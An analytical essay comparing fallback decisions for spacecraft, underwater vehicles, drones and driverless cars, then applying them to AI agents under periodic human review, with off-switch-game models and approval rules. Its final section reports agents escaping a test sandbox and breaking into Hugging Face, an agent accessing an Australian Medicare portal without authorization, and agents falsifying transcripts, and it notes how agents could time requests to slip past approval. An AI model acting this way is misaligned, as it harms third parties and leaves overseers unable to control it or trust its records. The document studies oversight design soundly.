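The operators had almost four weeks to correct the thruster settings, but nothing in the telemetry would have drawn attention to the problem, because the satellite had no reason to use the settings until the emergency. It would therefore be misleading to say that the team waited too long. A quick test on the ground would have helped more than any response on 26 March. The timing of the turn also mattered. This kind of fault is likely to occur when a satellite changes direction, so operators who can choose should schedule a turn shortly before a contact window in which somebody will examine the results.

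### When the batteries are running down

CAPSTONE, a 25 kg spacecraft on its way to the Moon, had the opposite problem. The American company Advanced Space was operating it to test an unusual lunar orbit for NASA. During or shortly after a course correction on 8 September 2022, the spacecraft began to tumble faster than its reaction wheels could control.

The operators declared an emergency, which gave them extra time on the Deep Space Network, but they had no telemetry for about a day. When telemetry returned, it showed that the spacecraft was using more power than its panels produced. The onboard computer kept resetting, and the propulsion system was too cold to use.

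Waiting would have been dangerous even though the team did not know the cause. In the valve example, acting became the better choice once a real fault had more than a one-in-three chance of destroying the satellite before the next pass. A spacecraft whose batteries will run out before the next contact exceeds that threshold. The team quickly reduced power consumption, and within days the panels were producing more power than the spacecraft used.

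CAPSTONE was still tumbling, but the team no longer had to hurry. The team spent several weeks warming the propulsion system, examining telemetry and simulating ways to stop the rotation. The most likely cause was a thruster valve that had stuck partly open, so using the thrusters early could have made the tumbling worse. The team stopped the rotation on 7 October, and CAPSTONE entered its lunar orbit on 13 November.

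The team therefore made opposite choices about the same fault, and both were reasonable. It also declared an emergency, as SOHO's operators did 16 minutes after the first safe-mode entry. SOHO's declaration got its operators a larger antenna and restored their telemetry. Declaring an emergency is a good way to get more contact time, but the team does not have to use that time to send commands.

### What separates the cases

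The most important differences are whether the spacecraft was stable, whether the operators could undo their command, and what would protect the spacecraft if the command failed.

| Decision | Was the spacecraft stable? | Could operators undo the command? | What remained if it failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOHO: switch off gyro B and leave safe mode | For the moment | Only while they had contact | A safe mode without a working roll sensor |
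| Voyager 2: send a high-power command | Yes | A missed command would change nothing | The October reset |
| Voyager 1 in 2026: wait for another contact | Unknown | They sent none | Onboard fault protection |
| CAPSTONE: reduce power use | No | Mostly | Probably very little |
| CAPSTONE: stop the tumbling | Yes, though it was still rotating | Not the fuel or the change in rotation | A spacecraft that could power itself |

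Hitomi is not in the table because its operators made no comparable decision during the emergency.

If a spacecraft is stable, operators should be slow to send a command they cannot undo. If its condition is getting worse, they should first look for a reversible step, such as switching off equipment. The hardest decisions come when the spacecraft is failing and every useful command is risky. MAVEN's team may have faced an extreme case of this. The orbiter had probably run out of power within hours, so the team had little to lose by sending commands without knowing whether it could receive them.

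Operators can undo a command only if the spacecraft can still receive another one when they discover their mistake. SOHO's operators could have switched gyro B back on after switching it off, but they spent the next 51 minutes continuing the recovery, and then telemetry stopped. Any command that affects power, pointing or the radio may therefore be harder to undo than it looks.

A backstop can also be weaker than it seems. SOHO's safe mode had worked four times, but the change to gyro A's commands had disabled an essential part of it. Hitomi's final backstop used settings that nobody had properly tested. Voyager 2's reset, by contrast, ran several times a year, and the accident had not affected it. Before relying on a backstop, operators should ask when it last worked and what has changed since.

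### Judging a decision by its result

These cases are a biased sample because agencies set up investigation boards after serious losses and publicize dramatic recoveries, but usually keep only an internal record of a safe-mode entry that a team resolves in an afternoon.

Suppose operators respond to 1,000 safe-mode entries. They hurry in 200 cases and lose the spacecraft in 2% of them. They take their time in the other 800 and lose it in 0.5%. Each approach produces four losses and four investigation reports, so someone who reads all eight would see no difference in risk, even though hurrying is four times as dangerous. Reports can also make hurrying look harmful when it isn't, because if nearly every team hurries, nearly every report will describe a team that hurried.

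SOHO was in no immediate danger before the recovery that caused its loss. To learn how often recoveries cause such losses, researchers would also need records of the uneventful ones.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. SOHO's operators were misled by a reading they expected to see, because a healthy gyro A would have read about zero if the spacecraft was not rolling. It is unfair to criticize them simply for trusting the wrong gyro, but much fairer to criticize them for skipping the check of gyro A, since their instructions already required it.

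Good results can mislead operators too. In March 1998, SOHO's team took a similar shortcut while recovering from safe mode and triggered another safe-mode entry. The spacecraft came to no lasting harm, which the NASA/ESA board thought had given the team false confidence. The NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue* adds that the earlier recoveries took place before the faulty change to the gyro commands came into use, so they were poor evidence that a recovery would work with the changed commands.

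A long run of successes can hide a serious risk. If a shortcut has a 5% chance of destroying a spacecraft each time, a team has about a 60% chance of using it ten times without a loss. In the valve example, waiting was the better choice even though it led to the loss of the satellite 3.8% of the time, so a team could make the right decision, lose the satellite, and face an investigation.

The same caution applies to the successful decisions. Trying to reach Voyager 2 early would have been sensible even if the probe had not received the command, because the reasons for trying did not depend on the result. The case for Voyager 1's wait is less settled. According to IBTimes UK, NASA suspects that the computer that collects and formats the probe's data caused the November data loss. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agency had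 not found the cause by its 27 November update. If engineers find a link to the October silence, people may call the wait a missed warning, but it would still have been a reasonable choice for a team that had no diagnosis and another contact due the next day.

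## How does the choice differ for underwater vehicles, drones and driverless cars?

A spacecraft in trouble can often enter safe mode and wait for the next contact. Other vehicles also have simple fallbacks: an underwater vehicle can float to the surface, a drone can fly home and a driverless car can stop. Whether these are safe depends on where the vehicle is at the time.

### Gliders that report from the surface

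Radio signals fade quickly in seawater, so an underwater vehicle far from its ship can use radio only at the surface. An underwater glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn some of that movement into forward travel. At the surface it finds its position by satellite, sends data and receives new instructions. The American manufacturer Teledyne Marine says its Redwing glider resurfaces every 8 to 12 hours.

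Pilots can order more frequent surfacing, but it takes time and energy. At the Redwing's average speed and climbing angle, a glider 1,000 m down needs about an hour and a half to reach the surface. Transmitting is expensive and uses a lot of power, according to Open Source Glider, a hobby project. The surface can also be more dangerous than the deep water. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) lists wind, waves, fog and ships among the hazards that autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) face there.

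Pilots therefore have to plan several dives ahead. The *Mid-survey Piloting Guide* covers gliders that record underwater sound and carry no altimeter, because its noise would spoil the recordings. The pilot has to set a maximum depth before each dive to keep the glider about 100 m above the charted seabed. In the guide's example, a glider surfaces at 12:05, 11.5 km from the line where the water becomes shallower than 1,000 m, and the pilot expects it up again at 17:00. At the Redwing's speed, it would cover about 7 km in that time and cross the line on the following dive. The 17:00 surfacing would then be the pilot's last chance to change the depth limit before the crossing. A pilot who sends the new limit at 12:05 can resend it at 17:00 if the first message fails.

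An underwater vehicle beneath ice cannot surface whenever it needs to check its position, so its navigation errors grow. *Improving Resource Management for Unattended Observation of the Marginal Ice Zone* proposes a glider that would study the edge of the Arctic sea ice with satellite contact about once a day. The glider would make trips of only about 10 km under the ice, return to known open water, and check for ice with sonar before surfacing.

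Running the sensors that help the glider find open water drains its battery, which leaves it less time to get there. The battery would hold about 10 kWh. With all the sensors on, the electronics would use 6.37 W on average, enough to empty the battery in about 65 days even without propulsion or communication. With only the essential systems on, they would use 0.37 W.

### The loss of Autosub2

In open water, an underwater vehicle with a serious fault can usually float to the surface and wait for its ship. Under an ice shelf (the floating edge of a continental ice sheet), it would float up against the ice and stop there.

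Autosub2, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) used for research by Britain's National Oceanography Centre, disappeared under Antarctica's Fimbulisen ice shelf on 16 February 2005, during its second mission under an ice shelf. Griffiths and Trembanis report that it was about 15 km from the seaward edge, beneath 250 m of ice. By 2007, only one other AUV had attempted a mission under an ice shelf, and it did not return from its first.

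Autosub2, a £1.5 million underwater vehicle, got into trouble and tried to float up, according to *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'* (Fazackerley, 2005). The official inquiry was less certain. Its board could not examine the vehicle and judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). If it was an abort, the system designed to save Autosub2 instead trapped it under the ice.

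The board thought the original fault most probably came from manufacture or assembly (52%) or from maintenance (25%). It accepted that the engineers had worked soundly but called their lack of formal risk assessment a major management weakness.

### Putting numbers on the ice

Griffiths and Trembanis began by asking how dangerous a known fault would be in a different environment. In 1999 a software bug left an earlier Autosub circling in the North Sea, where the ship's crew easily found it by its acoustic beacon. One expert put the chance of losing the vehicle to this fault at 0.1% in open water, 10% under sea ice and 70% under an ice shelf.

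For *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) asked ten experts the same question about 63 faults in Autosub3, the replacement vehicle. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010), uses eight experts' judgements.

The experts disagreed widely about how likely Autosub3's faults were to cause its loss under an ice shelf. One expert put the average chance per fault at 7% and another put it at 39%, according to *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009). Brito and Griffiths therefore made one model from the optimists' answers and another from the pessimists'. One fault had made Autosub3 abort its mission and surface, and the pessimists gave that fault an 84% chance of causing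 a loss under an ice shelf.

To turn these judgements into a risk for a whole mission, the researchers adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for survival data. The chance of surviving to distance *r* is

$$S(r) = \prod_{r_i < r}\left(1 - \frac{P(e_i)}{n_i}\right)$$

where *P*(*eᵢ*) is the judged chance that the fault at distance *rᵢ* would cause a loss, and *nᵢ* is the number of records that reach at least that far. For example, if 50 records reach 10 km and one has a fault there with an 80% chance of causing a loss, the survival estimate falls by 1.6%.

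The centre's director set a limit on the acceptable risk for each possible version of a 2009 expedition to Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier.

| Planned missions | Estimated chance of loss, optimists to pessimists | Director's limit | Distance to monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 26–56% | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 40–81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 53–86% | 20% | 43 km |
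| Full, with sea ice | 64–96% | 23% | 48 km |

Even the optimists' estimates were far above the limits. The team redesigned a faulty actuator and decided that before each mission under the ice, they would run the vehicle near the ship for the distance in the last column. In the optimistic model, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 km but by only 2 points over the next 70 km. Many faults would therefore appear while the ship could still recover the vehicle. The longest check, 48 km, would take nearly eight hours and use about an eighth of Autosub3's range.

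With these changes, the estimated risks in the 2008 report exactly matched the director's limits. The researchers had looked for monitoring distances that would meet those limits, so the match is not independent support for the model.

Autosub3 completed its first three missions under the glacier. On the fourth, its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice 55 km from the edge. Instead of floating up, it returned to open water with a damaged nose, a journey of about nine hours at its normal speed. Going back was clearly the better response, since even a poor chance of getting out was better than the almost zero chance of getting out by floating up under the ice.

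The same mission had helped reveal a ridge about 300 m high on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it. Three of the centre's own experts judged that the collision had carried a 58% chance of losing the vehicle. The team added this to the model, which gave a risk of loss of about 5% for each new mission and 9% for the two together. The director approved both missions, and they succeeded after a test run.

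A model is more useful if it includes new faults than if a team consults it only before leaving port. Independent experts had supplied most of the model's judgements, but only the centre's own experts judged the collision. The vehicle's return is also weak evidence for the estimates, because it would have been fairly likely to return even if the true risk had been several times higher. *A Bayesian Approach to Predicting Risk of AUV Loss* later extended the method to conditions the experts had not considered, with separate effects for the vehicle and its support ship.

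### When a drone loses its link

Hills, buildings, interference or a failed transmitter can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration's definition of "lost link" covers both the uplink and the downlink. When the pilot can no longer control the drone, it should carry out a manoeuvre planned beforehand.

The usual choices are to hold position, return, land or continue, and each can be dangerous. Suppose a delivery drone is 6 km from its base and 2 km from its destination. It flies at 10 m/s and would have a 5 m/s headwind on the way back. Its battery will last 25 minutes, including 3 in reserve.

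Flying home would take 20 minutes, so the drone can hold for only 2 minutes before it has to leave, compared with 12 in still air. If it lands immediately, it may come down on a road or in water. Continuing to the landing site would take just over 2 minutes with the wind behind it, and may be the safest choice if the site is clear. But if nobody can confirm that, the drone may land on someone.

Operators also have to decide how long an interruption must last before the procedure starts. A drone that turned back after every half-second dropout would rarely finish a flight, while one that waited several minutes might not have enough power left to return. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* describes a procedure, DO-400, for a link that fails for an unacceptably long time. RTCA is a standards organization whose guidance becomes official only if the FAA adopts it.

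Air traffic controllers have to keep other aircraft away from the drone, so they need to know what it will do. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* says a lost-link procedure should include at least the drone's route, altitudes, circling points and communications. The procedure should also name places to end the flight deliberately if recovery is not feasible. Controllers must have this information at their workstations.

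An earlier notice, FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, reserved radar code 7400 for drones that have lost their link. Controllers who see the code look up the drone's procedure and coordinate with others so the drone can follow it, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*. In April 2023, large drones still depended on individual authorizations and sometimes needed a chase plane or separate airspace, according to the FAA (2023).

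George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that manufacturers and operators used different lost-link procedures, which made drones harder for controllers to predict. This is a reason to limit the onboard software's freedom. A route that is slightly worse for the drone may be safer overall if everyone nearby knows it in advance.

If several drones are working together, another may be able to take over from one that loses its signal. In *Low-Altitude Agentic Networks*, Chong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a building blocking the signal from a drone that was tracking a target. When the drones could reroute the signal, change position or reassign the task among themselves, tracking typically resumed in 4.9 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds when a central controller made a new plan. The test measured whether tracking continued, but the blocked drone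 would still need a safe place to go.

### The queue for a human answer

A driverless car normally has a working link to people who can help it. The people may be too busy to answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street.

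Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that their choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day during a large power outage, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

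More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account, but the queue may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and people on the street could not have told a car with no connection from one waiting for an answer.

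Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has for each car, but invented numbers can show how such a queue forms. Suppose 1,000 cars share 12 helpers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a question and so can together answer 1,440 an hour. On a normal day each car drives for an hour between questions, so there are at most 1,000 questions an hour and hardly any wait. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, the hourly total will usually vary by only about 30, and the company may conclude that it has plenty of staff.

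In a power cut, every car has the same problem. If each one now drives for only 15 minutes between questions, the helpers cannot keep up. Once the queue settles, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{N}{c} - Z$$

where *N* is the number of cars, *c* the number of answers the helpers can give per minute and *Z* the driving time between questions. Here *W* is about 27 minutes, and 640 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any time.

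Doubling the number of helpers or halving the number of questions would reduce this to 280 cars, and doing both would remove the queue. Halving the questions is probably faster, since it means changing software rather than training 12 people.

Waiting for confirmation may be worthwhile when the answer comes quickly. Suppose confirmation prevents a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision that would cost €100,000, which makes it worth €10. If a stopped car costs other road users €2 a minute, confirmation is worth waiting up to five minutes for. A 27-minute wait would cost €54, and far more if an ambulance is stuck behind the car.

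### What Waymo changed

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then began updating the cars' software to give them information about power cuts, so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologized and said it had introduced a system to handle the most important problems first and given more training to the staff who answer its emergency hotline. According to SFCTA, city officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

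The update should reduce the number of questions, but it may also let cars cross when a person would have told them to wait. The 7,000 successful crossings are little help in judging this risk, because Waymo did not report how many of them a person had confirmed or how many attempts failed.

Putting urgent cases first makes sense even if the average wait stays the same, because a car blocking a fire station matters more than one on a quiet street. But the helpers may also have to move cars in a particular order. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, some Waymo cars were blocking one another, and a system that treats every car separately may struggle to clear them.

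Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks the power cut shows a need to regulate how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Regulators could, for example, require companies to show how long their cars would wait if most needed help within the same hour.

### Comparing the fallbacks

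| System and fallback | Cost of the fallback | Time until harm | Do many need help at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider in open water: surface | Some energy and a few hours of data | Usually hours or longer | Rarely |
| AUV under an ice shelf: float up | Probably the vehicle | Minutes to hours, depending on the fault | Rarely |
| Drone: hold, return or land | Depends on wind, battery and what is below | Seconds to minutes | Possibly, if they share a network |
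| Driverless car: stop | Low on a quiet street, high on an emergency route | Seconds in moving traffic, minutes if it blocks an ambulance | Yes, after a power cut or other shared failure |

Extra staff can help a driverless car only if its request reaches them. Axios warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake, flood or fire, when the phone networks may also fail. To prepare for this, the cars need something like a drone's lost-link procedure. They would wait a set time for an answer, then drive slowly to a place where they can stop without blocking the road. Firefighters would need to know the procedure in advance, as air traffic controllers do for drones.

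As on a space mission, the right fallback can change during a single journey. An AUV's fallback should be to float to the surface while it is in open water, and to turn back once it is under an ice shelf. A drone that can safely land in a field may have to keep flying when it reaches a town. The machine therefore needs a way to recognize where each fallback applies.

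## Does the same reasoning apply to AI agents that people check only at intervals?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, for example by running code, searching websites or sending messages. Its operators can usually reach it in under a second, so signal delay hardly matters. But someone who gives an agent a long task at 18:00 and checks the results at 09:00 has left it alone for 15 hours, the same length as the low-orbit satellite's daily gap in contact. The reviews are the agent's contact windows, and their timing depends on people's working hours.

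An agent can also do far more between checks than a satellite can. In the time between two satellite passes, a battery may warm by a few degrees, but an agent may take thousands of steps, each building on earlier mistakes.

### How much can go wrong between reviews

Suppose an agent goes wrong and starts taking *r* harmful actions an hour. The exposure, meaning the number of harmful actions it takes before people stop it, is *r* multiplied by the time they need to notice and stop it. If people review its work every *T* hours and the problem starts at a random moment, the next review is on average *T*/2 hours away. If that review reveals the problem and stopping the agent takes another *S* hours, then

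$$\text{exposure} = r\left(\frac{T}{2} + S\right)$$

Reviewers can also miss a problem. If each review has an independent 50% chance of revealing it, the average time to notice it is 1.5*T*, three times as long as if every review revealed it.

Shorter intervals help less when most of the damage comes from a few actions that nobody can undo. Suppose a faulty agent takes 125 wrong actions an hour. Staff can reverse 124 of them for €1 each, but the other, perhaps an email to a customer, does €1,000 of damage. Every review reveals the problem, and staff then need an hour to stop the agent.

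| Arrangement | Average time until the agent stops | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review every 8 hours | 5 hours | €5,620 |
| Review every 4 hours | 3 hours | €3,372 |
| Review every hour | 1.5 hours | €1,686 |
| Review every 8 hours, with approval for irreversible actions | 5 hours | €620 |

Even if someone watched constantly, the hour needed to stop the agent would cost €1,124. The approval rule is cheaper because it prevents the expensive action no matter how long the agent runs. If a healthy agent takes irreversible actions at the same rate, the rule interrupts people about as often as an hourly review would, but each time they read only one proposed email instead of 125 actions.

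The rule works only if the software recognizes which actions are irreversible and people refuse the harmful ones. If more than about a fifth of those harmful actions get through, hourly reviews are better. They are also better if an irreversible mistake costs less than about €290, because most of the damage then comes from an accumulation of small errors.

### How closely people watch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that use the company's Claude models. Of these actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, the same share as in the example. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, ranging from 87% on the simplest tasks to only 67% on complex ones.

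Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying records by hand. They could also have missed safeguards outside the data.

The company has more detailed records for Claude Code, its programming agent. Half of the agent's working periods lasted less than about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by a user. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. This figure then fell slightly.

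By default, Claude Code waits for a person to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. A later Anthropic study found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the program, which may help explain why many of them stop approving every step.

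Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of working periods compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because users move from approving each action to watching for trouble as they gain experience. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures do not show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

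On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action. It more often asked the user to choose between approaches.

### When should an agent ask first?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this choice with one robot and one person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot tries to maximize the value to the person but is uncertain what *U* is.

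A robot that decides alone has an expected value of max(*E*[*U*], 0), because it acts only if the average value is positive. A person who knows *U* and judges correctly allows the action only when it will do good, so asking has an expected value of *E*[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than the value of deciding alone, for the same reason that the planner in the land example never lost by learning more before choosing. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch.

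Waiting has no cost in the original game. If a delay costs *c*, the agent should ask when

$$E[\max(U,0)] - c > \max(E[U],0)$$

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. A person who allows the good action and blocks the harmful one raises this to 8, so asking is better when *c* is below 6. If later repairs could reduce the loss from 30 to 5, asking would be better only when *c* is below 1. This is another reason to save questions for actions that people cannot undo.

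How much an agent loses by waiting depends on what else it can do. Suppose an idle agent loses 1 unit an hour. If its question comes up at 18:00 and nobody looks until 09:00, it loses 15 units by waiting, and by the formula it should act alone. If it can work on other tasks and loses only 0.2 units an hour, it loses 3 units over the same wait and should ask. Operators can therefore make asking worthwhile by giving the agent other work. They can also have it look ahead for steps that will need approval and send its questions before the operators go home, as a satellite team uses its last pass before a long silence.

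### When the person gets it wrong

This result assumes that the person always judges correctly. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the expected value of asking falls from 8 to 6.6, and asking is better only if *c* is below 4.6. Above an error rate of about 43%, asking is worse than acting alone even if the answer comes immediately.

A reviewer who approves everything without reading it corrects nothing. Asking is then worth 2 − *c*, so the approval step adds delay but no protection. The same can happen with a careful reviewer who knows too little, a problem that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models. If the reviewer in the example has no information that distinguishes the good case from the harmful one, it makes sense for them to always approve, because the average value is positive.

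Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. The chance that this person allows an action is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, the person in the example blocks the good action 27% of the time and allows the harmful one 5% of the time, and asking is better while *c* is below about 3.6. Real reviewers may have the opposite weakness, since a dangerous action can be the hardest to understand.

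If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over acting alone is

$$\sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|P(C)$$

where *P*(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices closely follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it just as often but at random. With a delay, the difference has to be greater than *c*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

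Asking a person is not always worthwhile. In one of the original paper's examples, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent may wrongly apply this reasoning to a competent adult because its own estimates are wrong. Suppose the agent in the example puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 20%. It calculates that acting alone is worth 9.6 and asking is worth 9.9 − *c*, so it will stop asking once the loss from delay, *c*, exceeds 0.3, although the correct limit is still 6.

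Programming the agent to be less certain would make it ask more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. Operators can avoid relying on the agent's confidence by listing the actions that always need approval.

### How long discovery took in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The date comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

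| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test in progress, and they advise that stopping it is not necessary |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
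| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

OpenAI began containing the agents nine days after the break-in started and a week after it ended. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

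Containment began within about a day of the 19 July alert, but 23 days after the 27 June alert. A review shortens the exposure only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI acknowledges in hindsight that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped by a different route in later tests. But stopping a test is usually cheap. If it costs €20,000 and an escape would cost €2 million, then by the break-even rule from the valve example, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1%.

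The agents worked too fast for occasional reviews. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or more than 500 an hour. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by skybrian-links, covers the roughly 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July that investigators could recover. At that average rate, someone checking every eight hours would have had about 1,300 new actions to examine each time.

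An incident in Australia took much longer to discover. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament.

| Stage | Time it took |
|---|---|
| From the access on 19 June until OpenAI recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
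| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until a government team saw it | 1.5 days |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | 4 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Hourly checks would have saved at most a day and a half out of 88 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems also failed to detect the access, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

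OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept any continuing access, so the 88 days should not be read as 88 days of harmful actions. But the portal stayed vulnerable to others throughout, and this was one of at least four cases of access to Australian government sites known by September, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

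OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing old training and test runs, then waited about a month before telling the agency. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The wait-or-act calculation supports his view, because a mistaken warning takes the agency a few hours to check and the company can correct it the next day, while another intruder may find a vulnerable portal at any time.

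According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that it had reported a later case to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours began when the access happened or when it was discovered. This matters because a company could report every incident within two days of finding it and still take months to find one.

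In November 2026 the Australian government accepted recommendations that would require AI companies to report such incidents. Infobae notes that the government's statement set no deadlines and did not define when a model counts as out of control.

### If no answer comes

Under Claude Code's default settings, the agent doesn't take an action if nobody answers its request. An agent could instead go ahead after a set time, ask somebody else, or take a smaller step that people can undo.

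Silence can be a warning. The people who answer requests may be busy because other agents have gone wrong too, much as Waymo's helpers were during the San Francisco power cut. In the earlier example, going ahead has an average value of +2 when the chance of harm is 20%, but it stops being worthwhile when that chance reaches 25%. The chance rises that much if harmful requests go unanswered a third more often than good ones.

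A rule that treats silence as permission also makes the approval step easy to bypass. An agent that learns from experience could get more requests through by sending them when nobody is available. Operators who let an agent act after a set time without a reply should limit this permission to actions they can reverse at the next review.

Many irreversible actions have a reversible version. For an agent that does office work, the operators could set rules like these:

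| Task | What the agent does while it waits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a document that keeps old versions | Makes the edit and records it | Leaves it for the next review |
| Delete old files | Moves them to a holding folder | Keeps them there |
| Email a customer | Writes a draft | Does not send it |
| Change a database in use | Tests the change on a copy | Leaves the original alone |

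These rules keep most of the work moving, so they also reduce *c*. They still need a time limit in some cases. A draft warning a customer about tomorrow's delivery is useless the day after, so the agent should send the question to a second person before the deadline passes.

Stopping in the middle of a task can also do harm. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, a pause may leave staff with two incomplete lists. The agent should ask before it starts the move and have instructions for reaching a safe stopping point if a later question goes unanswered.

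### Where the comparison with spacecraft breaks down

Spacecraft operators sometimes receive false readings, as SOHO's team did from its gyroscopes, but those readings were not falsified to pass a test. An AI agent, by contrast, may write much of the record that people use to judge it. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although every case was small. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though those agents were often unreliable.

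Reviewing the agent's record more often does little to reveal actions that the record omits. An action missing at a 09:00 review will probably still be missing at 10:00, just as a biased sensor repeats its error. Operators need to compare the record with a second source that the agent cannot change, such as a separate log of its network connections, because the agent's own account may look complete when it is not.

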